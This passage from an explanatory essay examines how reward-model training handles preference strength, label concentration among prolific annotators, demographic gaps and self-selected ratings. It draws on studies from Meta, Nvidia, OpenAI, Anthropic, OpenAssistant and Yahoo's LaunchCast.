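loss = −ln σ(*d* − *m*)

Here *d* is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, *m* is the margin, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. A margin of 0 gives the ordinary log loss. With a margin of 3, the chosen answer has to score 3 points higher than the rejected one to bring the loss down to what the ordinary loss would be if the two scores were equal. Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four marks, and a second set a third as large.

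The slope of the loss gives the force, σ(*m* − *d*), with which a label widens the gap at the next update. At a gap of zero, a label with a margin of 3 has a force of 0.95 and a label with a margin of 0 has a force of 0.50. The strong label starts with less than twice the force of the weak one, and no margin could raise its force above 1. The ratio grows as training widens the gap. At a gap of 3, the forces are 0.50 and 0.05.

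The table shows how often Meta's helpfulness reward model picked the answer that raters had preferred.

| Raters' mark | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All comparisons | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

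Overall accuracy rose by at most half a percentage point. The largest gain, 1.6 points, came on the pairs where raters marked the strongest preference, while large margins slightly hurt accuracy on near-ties. These figures show that the model predicted strong preferences a little better, but not whether raters with strong preferences gained influence over other raters.

Margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes, and large margins did so more. A likely reason is that a margin widens the best-fitting gap between two responses' scores. For example, if 95% of the labels on a pair favour A and every label has a margin of 3, the best-fitting gap is 5.9 instead of 2.9, which would predict a 99.7% preference for A. Meta's team warned that the final stage of training can be sensitive to such changes in the scores.

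Meta dropped the margin for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes this to diminishing improvements once the team had more data. Meta still left out pairs with similar answers. If "similar" referred to the raters' marks, as it does in *Llama 2*, then preference strength still helped decide which labels Meta used. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), training on the strength of preferences "has not converged as a standard practice".

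### One strong label as three labels

Researchers at Nvidia had more success with a different loss. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, released direct comparisons of the answers in HelpSteer2, which annotators had made alongside their ratings. Three to five annotators compared each pair, and they had to pick a side and call it slightly better, better or much better. The researchers then multiplied the loss by a strength of 1, 2 or 3:

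loss = −*m* ln σ(*d*)

Under this scaled loss, a label of strength 3 has exactly the same effect as three identical labels of strength 1, so a stronger stated preference counts as more labels.

The table compares the losses at a gap of zero, using Llama 2's larger margins of 3 and 1 for the margin loss. The last column gives the share of raters that a minority marking "much better" must exceed to outweigh a majority marking "slightly better", assuming each rater always chooses the same side.

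| Loss | Force of "much better" | Force of "slightly better" | Share the minority needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Margin | 0.95 | 0.73 | 43% |
| Scaled | 1.50 | 0.50 | 25% |

The scaled loss can therefore reverse some results where plain comparisons favor the option with lower average utility. In one version of the two-group calculation, 30% of raters were nearly certain of A, and the other 70% always chose B despite having little at stake. A got 28.5% of the labels and lost. If the minority marks "much better" and the majority "slightly better", the scaled loss gives A 53% of the weight, and A wins. B would still win under the margin loss.

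The same marks can also make the fitted gap too large. In the original version, where the majority wavered, they would raise A's fitted gap from 0.26 to 0.89, well above the average utility gap of 0.60.

Wang and colleagues compared the three losses on RewardBench, starting from either a chatbot model or a reward model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings.

| Loss | Starting from a chatbot | Starting from the helpfulness model |
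|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The helpfulness model scored 93.0% by itself, so only the scaled loss improved on it. The researchers picked the version of each model with the highest RewardBench score, which probably inflates all of these figures. When they trained chatbots with DPO versions of the three losses, the advantage nearly disappeared. The win rates on Arena-Hard were 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9%, with a margin of error of almost three points.

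We can learn little about intense raters even from the gains on RewardBench, because the instructions reserved "much better" for large differences, such as one answer being correct and the other wrong. Annotators were told to choose "slightly better" when the difference was minor or "a matter of personal preference". A rater who felt strongly about whether answers should be blunt or gentle would therefore have had to choose "slightly better".

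For each pair, Wang and colleagues set the strength used in the loss by taking the three annotators' marks that were closest together and rounding their average. They dropped the pair if the three marks spanned more than two points or averaged out to about zero. The scale runs from −3 to 3 with no 0, so these rules removed every pair whose three marks disagreed about the winner. In the 7,118 remaining pairs, the loss therefore never weighed one annotator's strong preference against another's opposing one.

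The reward model's RewardBench score fell from 93.7% to 92.3% without this filtering, when the researchers used every annotator's mark and kept the pairs with widely spread marks. They also suggest that the scaled loss works partly because annotators make fewer mistakes when a difference is large. If so, preference strength served as a measure of reliability.

### How much a better answer is worth

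A mark of 3 doesn't necessarily indicate a preference three times as strong as a mark of 1. To get numbers that can be added and averaged, Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, used a method from economics. They asked five labellers to state the most they would pay for the better answer instead of the worse one, although no money changed hands. For some judgements, the labellers valued the difference against a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. They valued more than 25,000 pairs, which took an estimated 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better answer.

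In one pair of answers, to a question about common data structures, the dataset records a proper list as worth 6.34 more than an answer that consisted only of a spreadsheet error message. In another pair, which explained the term "nuclear family", the more formal and informative answer was worth only 0.13 more.

Whitfill and Slocum point out that choice rates can miss differences like this. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone would prefer one without dangerous medical advice.

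Their training method minimises the squared difference between the score gap and the stated amount. If several people value the same pair, the best-fitting gap is the average of their amounts, with amounts for the other answer counted as negative. In the two-group calculation, if raters honestly stated amounts in proportion to their stakes, the gap would be 0.60, the true average.

To check whether ordinary training already captures intensity, Whitfill and Slocum compared score gaps with stated amounts on pairs the models had not seen. Training on the amounts gave a squared error 56% lower than ordinary DPO. However, a model could achieve much of that reduction without learning anything about intensity. Always guessing the average amount gives half the squared error of guesses that vary as much as the amounts do but are unrelated to them.

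A better test asked labellers to choose between two whole models whose answers differed on only three prompts. Training on the labellers' stated amounts favoured the model they preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on their plain choices. The amounts seem to capture how a person weighs a large improvement on one prompt against small ones on others.

The results for ordinary chatbot training were weaker. A model trained on the amounts ranked the preferred answer higher 51.6% of the time, against 51.1% for DPO. Giving more weight to more valuable improvements raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. Training on amounts did worse on differences of style, at 55.6% against 66.7%, which is the expected trade-off if style is usually worth little. But most of these rates are close to guessing, and the unweighted ones ranged from 34% to 65% depending on the penalty for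 drifting from the starting model.

### Comparing strengths within a group

A stated amount or mark is easier to interpret next to others from the same person. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use only this kind of comparison. Their method works in three steps:

1. Sort the labels into groups where a sign of strength should mean the same thing, such as all the labels from one annotator.
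2. Rank the labels in each group by that sign. With response times, the fastest choice ranks as the strongest preference.
3. Train the reward model so that its score gaps follow the same order and all favour the chosen answers.

Slow readers don't lose influence, because the method never compares their times with anyone else's. In a group of two labels, the starting force is 0.67 for the stronger label and 0.17 for the weaker one, instead of 0.50 each in ordinary training. The total is 0.83 however much the times differ, so raters don't gain influence by answering everything quickly.

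In simulations, the method needed only 61% to 83% as much data as ordinary training to perform equally well. Real response times from MultiPref were much less useful, and reward models trained on them performed poorly. Kaufmann and colleagues think this may be because MultiPref's annotators also had to rate other qualities and justify their choices, which added to the recorded times. The poor performance is a setback for the theoretical result that response times can reveal a population's average preference, though a dataset with simpler questions would be a fairer test.

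Stated strength did little better. Ranking each annotator's clear preferences above their slight ones raised the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. Ranking comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed raised it by 3.0 points. Agreement was therefore the most useful signal, but it is a poor measure of how strongly any one person feels, and ranking by it puts the comparisons that divide people last.

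People might find it easier to compare two preferences than to put a number on one. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking which of two preferences is stronger, for example A over B or C over D. The model's current score gap for the weaker preference then becomes the margin for the stronger one. These margins adapt during training and don't require a rating scale.

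The researchers tested this on a small language model with 5,000 preferences, using GPT-4.1-mini to judge which preferences were stronger. A larger reward model scored the resulting chatbot's answers higher than those of an ordinary DPO model 62% of the time. The figure was 57% for margins based on AI ratings and 51% for the scaled loss. All the methods scored between 73% and 74% on RewardBench. The scaled loss had been the best of the three in the Nvidia experiments, so it isn't clear that any one loss is better in general. Because an AI model replaced the raters, the experiment also doesn't show how reliably people could answer such questions.

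### Strong marks without strong feelings

A rater may mark a strong preference because they care a lot or because they habitually use the ends of the scale. Chittepu and colleagues note that annotators who agree on which answer is better may still give inconsistent scores.

Suppose everyone has the same amount at stake. Forty per cent of raters prefer blunt answers and habitually call every preference "much better". The other 60% prefer gentle answers and call every preference "slightly better". Gentle answers should win whether we count votes equally or average utility, but the scaled loss gives blunt answers 67% of the weight. Under the margin loss, gentle answers would still win, because blunt answers would need the support of 43% of raters to win.

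This problem arises only when raters' habits are correlated with their tastes. If people who use the extremes of the scale are equally common on both sides, their extra weight roughly cancels out in a large pool. But developers could easily create an imbalance by hiring raters from two countries that differ in both tastes and rating habits.

Money doesn't provide a common scale either. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that money is a natural way to calibrate labellers against one another, but a dollar is worth more to a poorer person. In the Pell Grant example, the low-income students might offer the least even though they have the most at stake.

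Raters who know the rule can also gain by exaggerating. Under the scaled loss, someone whose preferences are all slight can triple their influence by marking every one "much better". If everybody does this, all labels have equal weight and the marks carry no information. The margin loss limits the gain because no label can have a force above 1. Training on stated amounts has no such limit. If 99 people would each pay 1 for answer B and one person claims to value answer A at 100, the average favours A.

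Paid annotators probably have little reason to exaggerate, because they rarely care how the finished model behaves. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers also earned bonuses for agreeing with one another, which rewarded them for giving typical answers. Volunteers who want to change a product they use have a much stronger reason to exaggerate. None of these experiments tested whether raters would exaggerate if they knew how training used their ratings.

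### Rescaling and rationing

One remedy is to rescale the amounts each person states. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, so a person who states 10, 20 and 30 counts the same as one who states 1, 2 and 3. Labellers then gain no extra influence by using large numbers out of habit or by exaggerating everything by the same factor.

The drawback of rescaling is that it also removes real differences between people. Someone who relies on a chatbot for medical questions and someone who uses it to settle pub arguments get similar total weight per label. That suits the equal-vote yardstick better than the average-utility one. Whitfill and Slocum justify rescaling with a proof that multiplying all of a person's utilities by a constant doesn't change which model that person prefers. This is enough for their purpose, which is to learn a single developer's priorities.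 But when training combines many people, the choice of constants determines how much each person counts.

Rescaling also requires a record of who gave each label and enough labels from each person to estimate their habits. Raters can still exaggerate selectively. A rater with 100 labels could report a huge strength for one preference and almost none for the rest. After rescaling, that preference would have about ten times the weight it would have had if all the reported strengths were equal. With 10,000 labels, it could have about a hundred times the weight.

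A developer could instead limit how many strong votes each rater gives, for example to ten "much better" marks per hundred comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum sketch a version in which labellers divide a fixed sum of money among all the prompts, but they leave studying it to future work. With a limit, raters can't mark everything as important, so they have to decide what matters most to them.

But a ration is unfair to a rater whose hundred comparisons include twenty dangerous errors, because the rater has to mark ten of them as minor. Raters also need to see all their comparisons before using their strong votes, or else guess how many to save. A strategic rater would save strong votes for contested questions of taste instead of using them on errors that everyone else will reject anyway, so the marks would no longer show which errors are the most serious.

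If raters may cast up to ten strong votes per hundred comparisons, a rater who completes ten times as many comparisons may also cast ten times as many strong votes.

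## When a few annotators supply most of the labels

*WebGPT* (2021) describes how OpenAI trained a model to answer questions by searching the web, using demonstrations and comparisons from 56 contractors. The five most active contractors supplied about half of the data, or roughly 10% each, while the other 51 averaged about 1% each. When data like this is pooled for training, the busiest raters have about ten times as much influence as a typical rater, regardless of how strongly any of them feel.

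### What developers have disclosed

Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Anthropic collected for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Many later experiments reuse this data. The workers, hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace for small online tasks, chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. If that share held for the final dataset of about 162,000 comparisons, the 20 workers supplied an average of around 6,500 each.

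Anthropic's researchers assessed these prolific workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and kept working with the ones they liked. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and didn't filter anyone by agreement. They later found that they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues hired only about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT so that they could communicate closely with people who did the work full-time. They don't report how much each contractor labelled, but an equal split would have given each person about 2.5% of the work. To save money, they usually had only one contractor judge each comparison, so that person's taste decided the label.

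Volunteer projects can have far more contributors and still depend on a few of them. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) released a public dataset from more than 13,500 volunteers, who wrote messages, rated them and ranked replies. Anyone could join. The volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, about 46 each on average, but a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the data. The paper shows this in a chart without stating the share. The researchers warn that the dataset probably overrepresents the values and interests of its most engaged contributors.

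OpenAssistant encouraged annotators to do many tasks by awarding points and publishing daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. It also limited the influence of the most active annotators by using a voting method to merge several people's rankings of the same replies. One person could vote on many more comparisons than anyone else but couldn't decide any of them alone, whereas a single contractor usually decided each comparison for InstructGPT.

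These disclosures date from 2021 to 2023, and developers of the leading chatbots have since published much less. Chalkidis found no further information about annotators in OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 through GPT-5. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention several companies that manage data workers, but not how much human feedback those workers supplied. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

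A company could meet every indicator in the main transparency survey without disclosing whether a few annotators supplied most of its labels. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, although the indicators and the set of companies had also changed. The indicators include each company's five largest sources of new human-generated data, the instructions it gave workers, and their pay, location and legal protections. They don't include how many people supplied the data or how much came from the busiest contributors.

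The early figures show that a few annotators supplied a large share of the labels in some influential datasets, but they can't show how concentrated the data behind current chatbots are. Some research still relies on small teams, such as the five labellers in Whitfill and Slocum's 2025 study.

### Can a model pick up one person's habits?

A prolific annotator could also affect a model if the model learns to recognise that person's habits. Geva, Goldberg and Berant tested this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), using three datasets that crowdworkers had written to train and test language models. For OpenBookQA, workers wrote multiple-choice questions based on science facts, and for CommonsenseQA they wrote questions that required everyday knowledge. For MNLI, they read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither.

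The researchers first trained BERT, a language model from Google, with and without a label identifying who had written each example.

| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Share from the top five | Accuracy without identity | Accuracy with identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 53% | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 70% | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 22% | 82.9% | 84.5% |

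Including the writer's name helped in every case, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. A name contains no information about science or logic, so it can only help if writers have habits that reveal the answer. For instance, a writer might tend to make the correct option the longest.

The model could often identify the writers without the label. In a second experiment, it had to attribute each example to one of the five most prolific writers or to "other". Its F1 score for each writer combines how many of that writer's examples it finds with how often its attributions are right, and a perfect score is 1. The score was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top writers of CommonsenseQA, and 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. It was below 0.5 for all the top writers of MNLI, who each contributed a smaller share.

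Geva and colleagues then tested the model on people whose examples it had never seen. From each dataset, they held out five groups of five less active writers and compared the model's accuracy on each group's examples with its accuracy on random test sets of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for all five groups, by 12 to 23 percentage points, though the individual figures are rough because each test set contained only about 45 to 130 questions. On the other two datasets, accuracy was lower for some groups and higher for others.

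To test whether the unfamiliar writers had simply written harder questions, the researchers held out each of the five most prolific writers in turn, then moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training data, removing other examples to keep its size constant. Accuracy on the rest of the writer's examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, more than would be expected if the questions were inherently hard. It barely changed on MNLI, which is much larger and less concentrated among a few writers.

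These experiments are strong evidence that models learn individual annotators' writing habits, and that testing them on the same annotators' work can overstate how well they perform. They are weaker evidence about preferences, because a rater who only chooses between two chatbot answers leaves almost no clues to their identity, while the workers here left many by writing whole sentences, including the wrong answers.

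Anthropic's dataset falls in between, because the crowdworkers wrote their own side of each conversation and then chose the replies. A reward model could learn to recognise a prolific worker's writing style and predict that worker's taste from it. This might reduce the worker's influence over everyone else, since the model could apply that taste only to similarly written prompts.

The closest test with preferences is more reassuring. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by contractors in the remaining group. Contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better. However, the researchers had favoured contractors who agreed with them during screening,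 which would make a new contractor easier to predict than a member of the public.

Pooling labels may also average out some personal quirks. On about 320 comparisons, Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model, though trained on crowdworkers' labels, agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Averaging over thousands of labels cancels out random mistakes but would not remove a taste that several of the busiest workers share.

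### Gaps between groups of people

If the people who supply most of the labels differ from the rest of the population, reward models should predict some groups' preferences better than others'. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, looked for such gaps in nine public reward models. They used ratings from PRISM, which has more than 1,500 participants from around the world who also provided information about themselves. For each pair of answers, they checked whether the reward model and the participant favoured the same one. The table shows the difference in agreement, in percentage points, between the best- and worst-predicted groups.

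| Trait | Smallest gap among the nine models | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 |

Some of these gaps are large, but the measure exaggerates them for traits with many categories. It compares only the two most extreme groups, and a small group can land at an extreme by chance. PRISM has about ten categories for religion and three for gender, so religion would tend to show a larger gap even if neither trait mattered. Each group's figure also counts every comparison equally, so it depends most on the group's most active members.

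In a second test, the researchers prompted language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, then had reward models score the answers. Answers written as a non-religious person averaged −6.33, and those written as a Buddhist averaged −7.23. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of that size means the non-religious answer would be preferred 71% of the time. Answers written as someone from the United States averaged −5.30, compared with −6.10 for Latin America and the Caribbean. The test measures how reward models score an AI's impression of each group, which may be a stereotype that actual members would also dislike.

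Li and colleagues suggest that uneven pools of annotators cause the gaps, but they don't test this. The original language model, the instructions to annotators and the choice of prompts could all contribute. To test the explanation directly, researchers could train the same reward model twice, once on all the labels and once with a limit on how many come from the busiest annotators, and check whether the gaps narrow.

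Their fix, FaRM, adjusts the finished reward model instead. It trains the model to give equal scores to paired answers written from the viewpoints of different groups, with a penalty for moving too far from its original parameters. The average gap in agreement across the nine traits fell from 5.5 to 3.1 percentage points for a model based on Llama 3.2, and from 5.9 to 3.4 for one based on Gemma.

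The repair lowered the Llama model's average score on standard tests of chat, safety and reasoning from 90.9% to 82.3%, and the Gemma model's from 65.4% to 60.8%. Part of the improvement in fairness comes from less accurate predictions for well-served groups. Training a model to give equal scores teaches it to ignore certain differences between answers, including some that people in every group may care about. This training adds no information about what the poorly served groups want.

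### Caps and equal weights

Developers could instead limit each person's influence before training. Suppose 100 raters supply 10,000 labels on one type of comparison. Five give 60% of the labels, or 1,200 each, while the other 95 give about 42 each. The five busy raters choose answer A 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses answer B 80% of the time. Both groups are equally consistent, so the busy raters' only advantage is that they gave more labels.

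With no limit, the share of labels for A is

0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.56

Pooled training therefore scores A higher, even though 95 of the 100 raters prefer B. The table shows the effect of capping the number of labels per person or giving each person the same total weight.

| Rule | Labels kept | Weight of the busiest five | Share for A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10,000 | 60% | 56% | 0.24 for A |
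| At most 800 each | 8,000 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| At most 400 each | 6,000 | 33% | 40% | 0.41 for B |
| At most 100 each | 4,500 | 11% | 27% | 1.01 for B |
| Equal weight per person | 10,000 | 5% | 23% | 1.21 for B |

A cap on labels per person has to be fairly low to change the winner. A cap of 800 discards a fifth of the labels and only produces a tie. A cap of 100 gives a result close to equal weighting but discards 55% of the labels.

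Developers can easily weight annotators equally by dividing each person's loss by the number of labels that person gave. Ouyang and colleagues did something similar for prompts. A contractor who ranked four answers produced 6 comparisons and one who ranked nine produced 36, but they averaged the loss within each prompt, so both rankings had the same weight. They did this to save computation and stop the reward model from overfitting, but the same division would work for people.

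Equal weighting keeps every label but loses information. Each label from an ordinary rater counts 28.5 times as much as one from a busy rater, so the result depends almost entirely on the 4,000 labels from ordinary raters. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the 10,000 labels are about as informative as 4,400 labels that all count the same, slightly fewer than the cap of 100 keeps. Equal weighting also increases the risk from careless raters, because someone who gave one label would have as much influence as someone who gave 1,200. A developer could avoid this by also requiring a minimum number of labels per person.

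Limits on how much each annotator contributed would have been expensive for the datasets above. Cutting the number of labels from each of WebGPT's five busiest contractors to the average of the others would discard about 45% of the data. Cutting the share from Anthropic's 20 most prolific workers from 80% to 50% would mean discarding 60% of the comparisons. If the data had cost $500,000, the price Lambert gives for a smallish contract, the discarded comparisons would account for $300,000.

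When everyone agrees that one answer is correct, discarding some of the busiest raters' labels makes the model worse for no benefit, because those labels are as useful as anyone else's. On a question of taste, though, the 1,200th label from the same person adds little about what other people want. A developer could therefore limit the number of labels per rater only on comparisons that tend to divide raters, although reward models are poor at identifying those.

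A developer can avoid losing labels by setting the cap before collecting the data and spending the same budget on more people. This requires recruiting and training a larger team and answering its questions, which is the work Ouyang and colleagues wanted to limit.

Neither yardstick justifies giving paid annotators more influence for labeling more. They have no claim to extra votes, and how many comparisons they complete depends on their speed and hours, not on how much is at stake for them. The case is less clear for volunteers, who may contribute more because they care more about the project. But OpenAssistant's power users may have been contributing to earn points, and caring about a project is different from having a lot at stake in a particular answer.

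Limits also can't correct for who joined. Among the OpenAssistant contributors who answered a survey, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. Giving each contributor the same weight would still leave a dataset made mostly by young men.

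## Yahoo's music experiment: volunteered ratings against requested ones

Equal weights give no influence to people who supplied no labels. To measure the effect of those missing labels, a developer has to know what they would have been, and ordinary feedback logs don't contain that information. In 2006, researchers working with Yahoo compared ratings that listeners to its internet radio service had volunteered with ratings the same listeners gave when asked about randomly chosen songs.

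### The same listeners, two sets of songs

Yahoo's LaunchCast service let listeners rate the current song from one to five stars and used the ratings to decide what to play them next. For *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2007), Marlin, Zemel and colleagues recruited American listeners through a link in the player, and 35,786 people took part over three weeks. Participants answered a survey, then rated ten random songs from a fixed list of 1,000, with a 30-second clip provided for each. The main analysis covers the 5,400 participants who had already rated at least ten songs on the list during normal listening.

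Ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer among the random songs than among the songs people had chosen to rate. Participants don't seem to have become stricter when asked to rate a song. In about 1,700 cases, someone had rated the same song both by choice and on request, and the two ratings agreed well.

The table compares what participants said about their habits with what they did. The last column is the estimated chance that a listener had volunteered a rating for a song on the list, depending on how many stars they would give it, counting "hate" as one star and "love" as five.

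| Opinion of the song | Say they rate such songs "very often" | Estimated chance of a volunteered rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 78% | 1.4% |
| Don't like | 64% | 1.1% |
| Neutral | 37% | 2.7% |
| Like | 73% | 6.3% |
| Love | 94% | 22.5% |

In the survey, 99% of people said they rate songs they love "often" or "very often", and 90% said so for songs they hate, but only 63% did for songs they feel neutral about. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, call this an "apathy effect". They explain that rating was the only way to influence what LaunchCast played, so listeners had good reason to rate songs they loved or hated, and little reason to rate songs they felt neutral about.

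The measured rates are much more lopsided. A listener was 16 times as likely to have rated a five-star song as a one-star song, and rated neutral songs more often than hated ones. This is probably because people have to hear a song before they can rate it, and LaunchCast played them music to their taste. The measured rates therefore depend on both which songs the service played and which ones listeners chose to rate. At these rates, a group of listeners who hated 16 songs for every one they loved would volunteer about as many fives as ones.

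Participants did not choose which songs to rate, but they did choose to take part. Everyone in the main analysis had clicked on a link and had already rated at least ten songs. The analysis excluded listeners who never rated anything, and so it does not measure how their tastes differ.

### Recommenders trained on volunteered ratings

Marlin and colleagues then trained recommenders on about 218,000 volunteered ratings from 10,000 listeners and tested them on 50,000 requested ratings of random songs. Their basic model sorts listeners into groups with similar tastes and ignores the reasons for missing ratings. At best, its predictions of the requested ratings were off by an average of 1.21 stars. Adding more groups helped it fit the volunteered ratings but made these predictions slightly worse.

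A second version included the response rates in the table, so it treated a missing rating as a sign that the listener probably didn't love the song. Its average error was 0.71 stars, about 40% lower. The researchers had estimated those rates from about 4,000 requested ratings by 400 participants whom they kept out of the test.

The improvement was much smaller when the model had to estimate the response rates itself. It tended to infer that listeners would have given two stars to almost every song they hadn't rated. Marlin's 2008 doctoral thesis also found that using a small sample of requested ratings led to much better predictions than estimating the response rates from volunteered ratings alone.

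A developer who tests only on volunteered ratings may not notice the problem. Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, compared five recommenders on both kinds of rating. The basic group model predicted volunteered ratings better than the two models that accounted for missing ratings, but those two were clearly better on random songs. In the extreme case where people volunteer only five-star ratings, a model that always predicts five stars would score perfectly on those ratings, even if people hated every song they hadn't rated.

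### Extreme opinions in online reviews

A much larger set of online reviews shows a similar pattern. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) collected more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms for *The polarity of online reviews*. On most platforms, the majority of reviews were at the positive end of the scale, with some at the negative end and few in the middle.

This shape doesn't prove that people with moderate opinions stay silent. People mostly buy things they expect to like, which could produce many good reviews even if every customer wrote one. But that would not explain why terrible reviews are more common than lukewarm ones. Schoenmueller and colleagues tested self-selection more directly with experiments, surveys and other data, and found that customers with extreme opinions were more likely to post. Reviews were also more polarised on platforms where customers were more selective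 about what they reviewed. Their working paper, *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews* (2019), called self-selection the main cause of the pattern, while the published version calls it an important cause.

They also found that self-selection makes reviews less informative. Columbia Business School's summary of the study advises shoppers to pay more attention to the number of reviews than to the ratings, because the number seems to reflect customers' preferences better.

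### A thousand users and 56 ratings

Suppose 1,000 people use a product. If all 1,000 rated it, 150 would give it a 5, 800 a 3 and 50 a 1. The response rate is 20% among people with strong opinions and 2% among everyone else.

| Rating | Users | Response rate | Ratings received | Share of users | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 20% | 30 | 15% | 54% |
| 3 | 800 | 2% | 16 | 80% | 29% |
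| 1 | 50 | 20% | 10 | 5% | 18% |

The average opinion is 3.2, but the average rating is 208/56, or 3.71. Underrepresenting the middle group shifts the average toward whichever extreme is larger. If there were as many enthusiasts as critics, the average would be 3 with or without self-selection, although the middle group would still be badly underrepresented.

Self-selection can also reverse a majority preference. Suppose the 150 enthusiasts want a chatbot to give answer A, while the 50 critics and the 800 people in the middle prefer answer B. With the same response rates, the developer receives 30 labels for A and 26 for B, so a model trained on the pooled labels scores A higher even though 85% of users prefer B.

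A could not have won through its supporters' certainty alone. In the two-group calculation, a 15% minority would have lost even to a majority that wavered, and here the majority never wavers. Each rater's pull is limited, but one group's response rate can be any number of times higher than another's. If the middle group responded 0.2% of the time, each enthusiast would have 100 times the influence of a person in the middle, instead of 10 times.

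Self-selection therefore lets intensity affect training even when the labels don't record it. This is a distortion by the equal-vote yardstick. Some extra influence could be right by the average-utility yardstick if the people who respond have more at stake, but response rates are a poor measure of stakes. LaunchCast's listeners volunteered far fewer ratings for songs they hated than for songs they loved, and a developer can't tell from that difference how much they cared in either case.

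### Weighting the quiet users up

The standard correction is inverse propensity weighting, which divides each rating by the chance of receiving it. A response rate of 20% gives a weight of 1/0.20 = 5, and a rate of 2% gives a weight of 50. In the example, the 30 fives then count as 150 people, the 16 threes as 800 and the 10 ones as 50. This gives the correct average of 3.2. The same weights would give answer B 85% of the total.

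The drawback of weighting is more random error, because 16 people now represent 800. By the usual formula for weighted samples, the 56 ratings are about as informative as 24 equally weighted ones.

It is also hard to know the response rates. A developer can see that 16 people gave a 3, but not how many others would have done so. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, solve this with a small sample of requested ratings and Bayes' rule:

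chance of responding, given a 3 = (share of 3s among volunteered ratings × overall response rate) / share of 3s among requested ratings

In the example, this is 0.286 × 0.056 / 0.80 = 0.02, which is the correct 2%.

Weighting can help even a developer who has requested ratings. Those ratings already give an unbiased estimate of the average, but a few thousand are too few to show who likes which of 1,000 songs. The developer can use them to estimate response rates, then use those rates to weight the much larger set of volunteered ratings, which can show individual tastes.

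Schnabel and colleagues tested this on Yahoo's data. They used 5% of the requested ratings, about 2,700, to estimate the response rates and kept the rest for testing. Weighting the training data reduced the recommender's squared error from 1.891 to 0.989, with nothing else changed.

They also ran their own experiment, in which 290 online workers browsed a simulated shop for the coat they most wanted to buy, then each rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. This time they estimated the response rates without any requested ratings, using details such as the shopper's age and whether the shop had promoted the coat. The squared error fell only from 1.202 to 1.093. The weaker estimates may explain the smaller gain, but the two datasets differ in too many ways to be sure.

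The response rates don't have to be exact. If the developer in the example thought the middle group responded 4% of the time instead of 2%, the weighted average would be 3.33, much closer to 3.2 than the uncorrected 3.71. In Schnabel and colleagues' simulations, even poor estimates of the response rates gave better recommendations than no weighting. But when users choose what to rate, judging the quality of such estimates is an open problem, according to the 2020 survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*.

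Weighting cannot correct for people who never respond. Suppose the product has another 200 users who would all rate it 1 but never leave feedback. The true average is now 2.83, but the weighted average stays at 3.2 because there are no ratings from this group to weight up. Schnabel and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every possible rating has some chance of appearing.

### Correcting chatbot feedback

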